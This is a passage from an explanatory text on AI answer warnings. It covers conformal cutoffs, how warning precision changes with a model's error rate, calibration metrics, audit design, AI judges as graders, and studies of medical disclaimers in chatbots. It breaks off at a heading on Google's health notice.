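The cost rule needs an accurate probability. Conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing a cutoff, needs only a score and a batch of answers that people have marked as wrong. The developer decides what share of errors to catch, say 90%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 99 wrong answers that played no part in building the score.
2. Sort them from least to most uncertain.
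3. Use the tenth-lowest uncertainty score as the cutoff.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above it.

If a new wrong answer resembles the 99 used to set the cutoff, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. In the ten lowest positions, it falls below the cutoff and gets no warning, so the system catches 90% of new errors on average. For n wrong answers and a target miss rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)α, rounded down, counting from the lowest. The argument holds even if the score is neither a probability nor a good measure of uncertainty.

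The 90% is also an average over all the batches the developer might have collected. The cutoff from a particular batch of 99 will usually catch between 84% and 95% of errors in the long run. A larger batch narrows that range.

The method does not limit false alarms, so a poor score can meet the target by flagging almost everything. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used it to look for answers that their source documents did not support, with a target of catching 95% of them. The scores mostly measured how similar the answer was to the source. On artificial errors, made by swapping answers between questions, the detector met the target with no false alarms. On three collections of real errors from older models, it caught 94% to 97% of the errors but flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the good answers. In the last of these collections, GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers directly, flagged only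 7% of the good answers but caught only 67% of the errors.

Semantic entropy has a similar problem because it gives the lowest possible score, 0, to errors that a model repeats every time. If ten or more of the 99 wrong answers are repeated errors, the tenth-lowest score among the 99 is 0, and the system flags every answer. Repeated errors also limit the method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), which uses agreement between samples to control how many wrong answers reach the user. A developer whose model makes many of them has to accept a lower detection rate or find a better score.

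Calibrating on right answers limits false alarms instead. With 99 right answers, the system flags a new answer only if it is more uncertain than the tenth most uncertain of these, so at most 10% of right answers get a warning. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses this method to combine several scores. The method does not control the share of wrong answers that get a warning, and that share can drop substantially.

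*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detection this sacrifices in a test on phishing and spam email. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. With Claude Sonnet 4's scores, an ordinary cutoff flagged 4.0% of them and the conformal cutoff flagged 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across all the messages, so there were few possible cutoffs and the method had to use a very strict one. Averaging the scores from three varied runs produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%. Chatbots that state their confidence in round numbers are likely to cause the same problem.

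### Uncertainty alignment, from robots to text

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal calibration to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. They called their goal "uncertainty alignment", meaning that the robot should ask only as often as it needs to reach a task success rate chosen by its user. Moore and colleagues instead use the phrase for a match between a model's uncertainty and people's.

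In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible actions and assigns each a probability. The system keeps every action whose probability is above a cutoff, which it has calibrated on earlier scenarios (400 in a typical experiment). If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If actions for both bowls remain, the robot asks which one the person means.

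With a success target of 85% in the kitchen tests, the robot chose a right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. With a simpler, uncalibrated rule, it had to ask for help in 81% of trials to do equally well, and a robot that never asked was right 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, a weaker model at this task, the system still reached 87%, but it asked for help in 86% of trials. Calibration can meet the success target even with a weak model, but the person then has to answer more questions.

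The promise depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which is harder to ensure for a public chatbot than for one kitchen. If a cutoff catches 98% of errors on trivia and 82% on mathematics, it catches 90% over an equal mix, but the rate drops towards 82% when exams approach and most questions are about mathematics. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tested this with trivia and school mathematics questions, calibrating on wrong answers from Llama-3-8B. Detection was close to the target on average but varied widely as they changed the mix. It became much steadier when they gave more weight to the old errors most similar to the new question, though this helps only if the old errors include similar ones.

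Cutoffs are harder to set for a new kind of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on all tasks but one and tested them on the one left out. A conformal cutoff was meant to let through no more than 30% of wrong answers. It let through 25% on average, but 47% or more in a fifth of cases. It also rejected many right answers, because the probes no longer separated right answers from wrong ones well.

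The cutoff can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, had eight small models select sets of multiple-choice options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. They then changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision at which the model ran. On a difficult exam-style benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, 64% on average when they did not, and 51% in the worst case. The drop was much smaller for other combinations of model and benchmark, so a developer can't predict its size without testing. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar failure when researchers calibrate a model answering alone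 and then let it read other AI agents' answers.

### Why fewer errors can make warnings less precise

How often a warning appears depends on the detector and on how often the model is wrong:

warning frequency = (detection rate × error rate) + (share of right answers flagged × (1 − error rate))

A detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would flag 240 of 1,000 answers from a model that gets 200 wrong, and 160 of the flagged answers would be wrong. With a better model that gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, it would flag 114 answers, of which 16 would be wrong.

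| Per 1,000 answers | 200 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| All warnings | 240 | 114 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 4 |
| Warning precision | 67% | 14% |
| Unflagged error rate | 5.3% | 0.45% |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors but still gets almost half as many warnings, because there are more right answers for the detector to flag by mistake. Two in three flagged answers from the weaker model are wrong, compared with about one in seven from the better model. Users who judge the system by its warnings may well conclude that it has become worse, although its unflagged answers are now much less likely to be wrong.

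A flag is eight times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one, so it multiplies the odds of error by 8. The weaker model's odds of error rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The better model's rise from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%. Elkan gives a general formula for adjusting probabilities to a new error rate. It assumes that right and wrong answers each keep the same spread of scores. That may be optimistic, because results from Tan and colleagues suggest that a larger share of a better model's errors will be ones it repeats every time.

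The most accurate detector that Bista and colleagues tested caught 99.5% of the unwanted emails and flagged 0.6% of the legitimate ones. When about half the messages were unwanted, 99% of its flags were right, but only 78% were right when the researchers reduced that share to 2%. Warnings will therefore look much more precise on a test set with many deliberate errors than they are in actual use.

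### From warnings to decisions

Whether these warnings help depends on what users do with them. Suppose users accept every unflagged answer, and a decision is correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| What users do with flagged answers | Correct decisions, 200 wrong | Correct decisions, 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them all, as if there were no warnings | 800 | 980 |
| Reject them all | 880 | 898 |
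| Check them all, always correctly | 960 | 996 |
| Check them all, correctly 90% of the time | 936 | about 985 |

With the same detector, rejecting every flagged answer raises correct decisions from 800 to 880 for the weaker model but lowers them from 980 to 898 for the better one, because users of the better model avoid 16 errors but reject 98 correct answers.

This count treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, as in the recipe example, so rejecting every answer with a warning helps only if warning precision is above 50%. If accepting a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, precision would only have to be above 5%. The better model's warnings would then be worth having even though six out of seven were false alarms, because rejecting the answers that carry them would prevent 304 units of harm and cause 98.

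Checking changes the result because a false alarm then takes up some of the user's time instead of losing them a good answer. With perfect checks, the warnings improve decisions for both models, but users must make 240 checks for the weaker model and 114 for the better one. To do better than accepting everything, users must judge at least 86% of flagged answers correctly for the better model, but only 34% for the weaker one. Real users respond in a mixture of these ways, and some will skip the check when they are busy.

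### Resetting the cutoff when the model changes

A better model doesn't change the 5% threshold for a drug dose, as long as B and C stay the same, but it does change the score that corresponds to a 5% chance of error. If the weaker model's cutoff stays in place, a flagged answer's chance of error falls from 67% to 14%, and answers just above the cutoff are even less likely to be wrong.

For recipes, the developer would have to raise the cutoff a long way. Suppose a stricter cutoff flags 30% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones. The better model then gets about 11 warnings per 1,000 answers, and 55% of those warnings are on wrong answers. If users reject all the flagged answers, correct decisions rise from 980 to 981. The warnings no longer do harm, but they barely help, and 14 of the 20 errors go unflagged. With an accurate model, low stakes and a detector of this quality, it may be reasonable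 not to warn at all.

If warnings about drug doses appear when the chance of error is 5% or more, a model that gets 20% of doses wrong will probably need one on nearly every answer, and users will learn little more from it than from a standing notice. At an error rate of 2%, most answers can fall below the threshold, and the warning starts to distinguish the risky ones.

A conformal cutoff also needs resetting. If the new model's errors score like the old ones, the cutoff will keep catching 90% of them, but precision falls as errors become rarer. If they score differently, the 90% no longer holds either. Bista and colleagues recommend a fixed order after every update: freeze the new model, collect fresh examples, score them, recalculate the cutoff, and only then release it. Guaranteeing a detection rate requires more checking as models improve. Finding 99 wrong answers takes about 495 checked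 answers at an error rate of 20%, and about 4,950 at 2%. Right answers are easy to find at either rate, so keeping a limit on false alarms up to date requires much less checking.

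## Measuring whether warnings match errors

The most obvious way to test a warning is to compare it with whether the answers were wrong. Researchers also compare a model's uncertainty with its internal doubt, with people's uncertainty about the same question, and with what readers believe after seeing the answer. "Uncertainty alignment" can refer to any of these comparisons, which is why Ren and colleagues use it differently from Moore and colleagues.

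### What a warning can match

Suppose a model gives Paraguay's 2022 census count as the current population on every run, without a warning. This is a missed error if the standard is factual accuracy, but leaving out the warning was right if the standard is the model's internal doubt, because the answer never varies. If most people would be unsure of the figure, the model is also more certain than they are. A reader who sees seven exact digits will probably believe them.

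| Reference | What researchers compare | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | Warnings or confidence with graded answers | Warning precision, detection rate, calibration error, Brier score, AUROC |
| The model's internal doubt | Its wording with the spread of its repeated answers | Faithful uncertainty |
| Human uncertainty | The model's uncertainty with people's disagreement or hesitation | Correlation across questions |
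| The reader's belief | Readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own | Users' calibration gap |

Only the measures in the first row show whether warnings appear where the errors are, and good results on the other measures don't guarantee good results on these. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to judge how sure various hedged answers sounded. The confidence ranges the speakers gave did not match the confidence of the models that used such phrases.

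*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) explains that a model whose confidence matches the split among human annotators can look miscalibrated against the answer key. Suppose 70% of annotators call each of 100 comments sarcastic, and the answer key uses the majority label. A model that gives every comment a 70% chance of being sarcastic matches the annotators exactly. But all 100 of its answers are correct according to the key, so by that measure its confidence is 30 points too low.

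### Equal frequencies, different errors

Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and flags 200 answers. Its warning rate equals its error rate, but that would be true even if it chose the 200 flagged answers at random.

| | Flags at random (on average) | Good detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |
| Missed errors | 160 | 40 |
| Warning precision | 20% | 80% |
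| Unflagged error rate | 20% | 5% |

False alarms equal missed errors in both columns, as they always do when the number of flagged answers equals the number of wrong answers. Errors caught count toward both totals, so subtracting them leaves equal numbers of false alarms and missed errors. A developer who reports that false alarms and missed errors are "in balance" is therefore only repeating that warnings are as frequent as errors.

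Medical statisticians treat this kind of match as a bare minimum. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of calibration for scores that predict disease. The weakest requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate of disease. Equal frequencies aren't a sensible target for many warnings. When a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with drug doses, a good system flags many more answers than are wrong.

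### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares stated confidence with accuracy in more detail. A researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. These are the results for a made-up system that answers 1,000 questions:

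| Answers | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 94% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 300 | 85% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 70% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| | | | **ECE** | **0.070** |

Most of the 7-point average gap comes from the 200 least confident answers, where warnings matter most. If the developer trusted the 70% figure and flagged answers with at least a 50% chance of error, none of these 200 would get a warning, although 55% of them are wrong.

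The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half its answers and 70% for the rest, and gets 80% of each half right. With one group for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.10. With all the answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0. Very narrow groups can make the ECE too high, because a group with one answer can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%. Moore and colleagues use a procedure that creates the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises with confidence.

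The main weakness of ECE is that it can be 0 even when a system's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that states 80% confidence every time and gets 80% of its answers right has an ECE of 0. Changing how answers are grouped doesn't fix this, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone for this reason.

### Brier score, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

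Other measures do distinguish this constant system from the one in the table, which also gets 800 of its 1,000 answers right.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score splits into three parts:

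Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and equals 0.160 for both systems here. The system with varied confidence has a score of 0.013 − 0.034 + 0.160, or 0.139. The constant system has perfect calibration but no resolution, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.160, or 0.160.

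AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration, so subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure would leave it unchanged. Ties count as half, so a system that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.50.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher removes the least confident answers step by step and plots the error rate of the remaining answers (the risk) against the share that remains (the coverage). If the system flags those answers instead of removing them, the risk is the error rate among unflagged answers. The curve shows this rate for every possible warning frequency, so it is the most useful of these measures for choosing a warning cutoff.

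| | Varied confidence | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Error rate, all answers | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate, 800 most confident answers | 11% | 20% |
| Error rate, 500 most confident answers | 6% | 20% |

ECE is the only measure here on which the useless system does better. If confidence varied between answers, flagging the 200 least confident would catch 110 errors, compared with about 40 for random flags and 160 for the good detector.

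Recalibration can lower ECE a lot without making warnings much better. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression, which adjusts confidence scores without reversing their order, halved one system's ECE to 0.164. The area under the system's risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell only slightly, to 0.076.

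A good AUROC isn't enough either, because a score can rank cases well and still overestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two scores for heart disease risk on 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second score overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have been selected for treatment using the first score and 206 using the second. An error score that overestimated risk to the same degree would produce nearly twice as many warnings as it should. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a calibration gap, a ranking measure and a score like Brier's together, which seems right.

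### How far the measures diverge in recent models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored.

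The model's estimates still had some value for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because it rests on only nine successes, some of which shared a proof strategy. The model also made its estimates before starting work, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

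On an easy test, a model that always states high confidence will look better calibrated than it is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simple chart-reading quiz, and it got 97.1% right with an average stated confidence of 97.9%. On harder questions about financial documents, only 82.9% of its 123 answers were right. Sánchez warns that a model's stated confidence on such work is the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

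Outsiders often have to run such tests themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Comparing models with people

In May 2026 Moore and colleagues published a comparison of human uncertainty with that of 30 open models. The 30 consisted of 15 models, each tested before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They had 1 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

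Three question sets came with human answers: 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, 504 reading-comprehension questions, and 8,724 survey questions with no right answer, such as naming something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. A fourth set, without human data, served as a baseline for calibration. The researchers measured human uncertainty by the entropy of people's choices, scaled from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. For general knowledge, they also used response times. They correlated these human measures with uncertainty measures based on each model's token probabilities.

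The correlations were mostly positive but weak to moderate. They were clearest on multiple-choice general knowledge, where the best measure for Gemma 2 9B reached only 0.32, inconsistent on reading comprehension, and very weak on the survey questions. When the models had to write their own answers to the general-knowledge questions, the correlations almost disappeared. Larger models were not consistently more similar to people. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) had reported strong alignment for numerous measures, but the broader study's weaker results are a reason to expect less.

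After instruction tuning, similarity to people and calibration got worse on the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, but some calibration measures improved on the open-ended version. Terranova and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how confidence is measured. In their tests of 23 versions of open models, tuning worsened the calibration of scores based on token probabilities and repeated samples, but these scores generally became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Confidence the models stated in words or percentages became better calibrated. For warnings, better ranking may be worth some loss of calibration, because a developer can recalibrate the scores afterwards.

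Moore and colleagues also conclude that the models were mostly better calibrated than people, whose average calibration error was 0.21 to 0.23 on multiple-choice questions and 0.445 on open-ended ones. The comparison favours the models because they averaged people's errors question by question but calculated the models' errors over groups of questions, where overconfidence on one question can cancel underconfidence on another.

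### Auditing a deployed warning

A developer who grades mainly flagged answers will overestimate the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that get flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show why in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, using an invented cancer-screening programme. Scans look abnormal in 100 of 500 people, and 75 of the 100 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is equally common in the people without biopsies in each group, about 67 people with abnormal scans and about 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan's real detection rate is about 57%.

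A minimum audit of a warning avoids this mistake as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a wrong answer before grading anything.
2. Count the flagged and unflagged answers from a recent period of real use.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Have people grade both samples by the same rule, without showing them the warnings, since a grader who sees one may look harder for a mistake.
5. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the size of its group, and calculate warning precision, detection rate and unflagged error rate from the results.
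6. Report these rates with error margins, overall and by subject, language and stakes.
7. Repeat the audit after every update to the model, its search tool or the cutoff.

Suppose the good detector from the earlier example handles 100,000 answers and flags 20,000. If graders check a sample of 400 answers from each group, they should find about 320 wrong answers among the flagged and 20 among the unflagged. Combining the samples directly would give a detection rate of 320/340, or 94%. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives 16,000 flagged errors and 4,000 unflagged ones, so the detection rate is 80%.

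The error margin depends mostly on those 20 missed errors. A suitable method is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n graded answers is wrong, its 95% limits, with z = 1.96, are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 20 of 400 unflagged answers are wrong, the Wilson interval for the unflagged error rate is 3.3% to 7.6%. Even if warning precision were known exactly, the detection rate could be from 72% to 86%. With only 100 unflagged answers, 5 of them wrong, the range would be 64% to 90%, so extra grading should go mainly to unflagged answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because the simpler textbook formula is unreliable when errors are few. If graders find no errors in 100 answers, the simpler formula gives a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's upper limit is 3.7%.

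Developers can also use confidence scores to decide which answers to grade, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions by sampling at random within bands of stated confidence and weighting the results by band size. With 200 graded answers, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when the same number of answers came from each band, and 2.5 points when more came from larger bands.

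A warning can work badly for some groups of users even when its overall rates look good. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, calibration was significantly better in English than in five of the six other languages, all but French, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain the effect of language. All seven languages are widely used, so the gap may be larger for a less common one like Guaraní. Detailed breakdowns require a lot of grading, though. Four subjects, three languages and two levels of stakes make 24 combinations, and 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers in each would mean grading 4,800 answers. Most developers will have to report results separately by subject, by language and by stakes, and take extra samples where the stakes are high.

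A better model still needs a new audit, because newer models are not always better calibrated (*ConfidenceBench*, 2026). In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than an open model with 32 billion parameters on the same 300 questions, but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 versus 0.125). Comparisons between audits should also account for error rates, because precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good. *Auditing the Judge* compares detectors fairly by having each flag the same number of answers.

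### Grading with an AI judge

Using a language model as the grader saves work but can distort the rates. Suppose the grader marks 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers as wrong, and it grades all 100,000 answers from the good detector.

| | True rate | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Warning precision | 80% | 65% |
| Unflagged error rate | 5% | 8.75% |
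| Detection rate | 80% | 65% |

The overall error rate happens to come out exactly right, because the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel, but the warning looks much worse than it is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, discusses a standard correction, which can take this form:

true error rate = (m − f)/(d − f)

Here m is the share of answers the judge marks as wrong, d is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and f is the share of right answers it marks as wrong. For the flagged answers, (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) equals 80%, the true share that are wrong.

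The developer has to estimate d and f from answers that people have graded, and the estimates may not hold for other answers. When Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge biology answers, d − f was 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for those from another. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger. Flagged answers may be harder to judge than unflagged ones, so the developer would be wise to estimate d and f separately for each group.

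Using a judge model may also save little human grading. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of judge and answering models and found that the judge reduced the number of human grades needed, compared with grading a random sample by hand, in only six pairs. On questions with images, it did so in none of the 56.

### Answers that are partly right

All these calculations require judging each answer as right or wrong, which is often hard for a long answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define calibration for open-ended text.

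A system's error rate can differ greatly depending on whether the auditor counts false claims or answers that contain them. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, 33% of 20-claim answers contain at least one false claim. Treating any false claim, however minor, as an error would make warnings on a third of these answers look justified. But scoring answers by their share of correct claims can hide a serious mistake, because a ten-claim answer about a medicine scores 90% even if the one false claim is the dose.

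It makes sense to report rates both by claim and by answer. Grading by claim shows whether the warnings are on the right sentences. Grading by answer shows how often a reader would meet an important error, which the auditor could define as one that would change what the reader does. Graders also need a list of what a good answer must include, because checking claims one by one can't reveal omissions, such as a dangerous drug interaction that the answer failed to mention.

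Error margins for claims should account for errors clustering within answers. A hundred answers may contain 2,000 claims, but if most of the false claims come from five answers about the wrong person, the sample provides much less information than 2,000 independent claims would. The auditor should sample whole answers and calculate the margins by repeatedly resampling them.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Moore and colleagues had two people grade each open-ended answer and a third settle disagreements. They dropped two questions, one because a political office had a new holder since the key was written. Sánchez found that 2 of 41 questions conflicted with their source documents. Small disputes matter most for unflagged answers, where errors are rare. If the unflagged error rate is 5% and graders disagree about another 3% of those answers, the rate could be as high as 8%, which would lower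 the good detector's detection rate from 80% to 71%.

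## How often deployed systems warn, and what lawmakers have tried to require

Outsiders can rarely audit a warning this way, because they don't have a company's records of flagged and unflagged answers. But they can measure how often systems warn by asking several of them the same questions and counting the replies that contain a warning. Two large counts of this kind cover medical advice.

### Medical disclaimers in older and newer models

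Between late February and mid-April 2025, Sharma and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek 500 medical questions and 1,500 images. The questions came from popular web searches, with 100 in each of five subjects. The images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin, each with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The researchers submitted every item to each model three times. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewed them by hand. They counted only explicit statements of the model's limits, not advice to see a doctor.

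| Release year | Models | Replies to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from five companies | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.97% |

The journal version appeared in npj Digital Medicine in October 2025. According to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, it has the same headline figures and covers 18 models.

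The low figure for 2025 is well supported. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in 1,500 replies each, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%. The steady decline is less certain. The researchers tested all the models in 2025 and grouped them by release year, so the figures don't show what the public saw in each year. The reported fall of 8.1 percentage points a year is the slope of a line through four yearly averages, the first of which is based on a single model.

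The 2024 average also depends mostly on one model. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies, compared with 7.3% for Claude 3 Opus and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other eight models averaged about 1.3%, so most companies' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

The subject of the question made a large difference too:

| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All models |
|---|---|---|
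| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication and drug interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Medication questions drew the fewest disclaimers, although a wrong dose or a missed interaction can do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may put more weight on emotionally sensitive subjects than on clinical accuracy.

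For images, they report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their own results for four individual models, which have a simple average of about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin pictures, at a rate of 3.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin pictures.

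Successive versions of one model provide better evidence of a decline. On mammograms, GPT-4o's warning rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and 0% in the November version. Sharma and colleagues couldn't find out what OpenAI had changed, because companies don't publish how such safety features work.

### Why the correlation with accuracy says little about errors

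Sharma and colleagues also compared how accurately each model diagnosed the images with how often it gave a disclaimer. The correlation was −0.64, so more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. For individual image types, the correlation was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin pictures.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that disclaimers track errors. But each data point is a whole model, and the reported p-value implies that there were only about 15 of them. The correlation contains no information about which of a model's answers carried the disclaimers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 images, gets 400 wrong and adds a disclaimer to 300 replies. Those 300 disclaimers could fall in very different places:

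| | At random | Mostly on wrong answers | Mostly on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a disclaimer | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Right answers with a disclaimer | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Share of disclaimers on wrong answers | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Error rate without a disclaimer | 40% | 23% | 49% |

In all three cases the model is 60% accurate and has a disclaimer rate of 30%, so each case would add the same point to the correlation. The model would serve a patient well in the second case but mislead them in the third.

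The correlation may simply reflect when the models were released. Newer models are generally more accurate, and their developers may have dropped disclaimers for unrelated reasons, such as making replies read better. Sharma and colleagues treat the correlation as a safety concern because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. But a more accurate model makes fewer errors, so fewer warnings are not necessarily a fault. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare how often the same model warns in its right and wrong replies.

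Models gave disclaimers significantly more often for pneumonia, malignant skin conditions and suspicious mammograms than for normal or benign images. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category. Disclaimer rates therefore rose with the seriousness of the finding, which is different from how likely the model is to have misread it, since an obvious tumour may be easier to identify than a faint one.

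### Counting advice to see a doctor

The 2025 models almost never gave disclaimers, but a few months later Reis and colleagues found that 97% of replies recommended a professional. The results differ mainly because only Reis and colleagues counted referrals. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its replies to Reis and colleagues contained an explicit or urgent referral to a doctor. The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues kept only messages from patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them, and a referral is a more natural reply to such a message than to a question about whether two drugs interact.

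Of the 160 replies to high-urgency cases, all but four contained an explicit or urgent referral. The models told patients to seek help urgently in 213 replies, only 15 of which were for low-urgency cases. These urgent referrals appeared mostly where they should, so models can sensibly vary their cautions with the patient's condition. However, Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was accurate, so their results can't show whether the stronger referrals accompanied worse answers.

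A smaller study, *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, examined 40 replies from each of four chatbots. Researchers had safety concerns about 6 replies from ChatGPT, 8 from Claude, 17 from Copilot and 25 from Gemini. At least one coder found overconfident wording in 19 of Gemini's 25 but in none of Copilot's 17, so checking only for such wording would have missed all of Copilot's. The usual problem with those 17 was that they didn't refer the patient for an examination.

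Both of the larger studies accessed the models through programming interfaces, which return only the text of a reply. People using a website or an app may also see a notice around that text, and the company decides separately where to place it.

### Google's health notice

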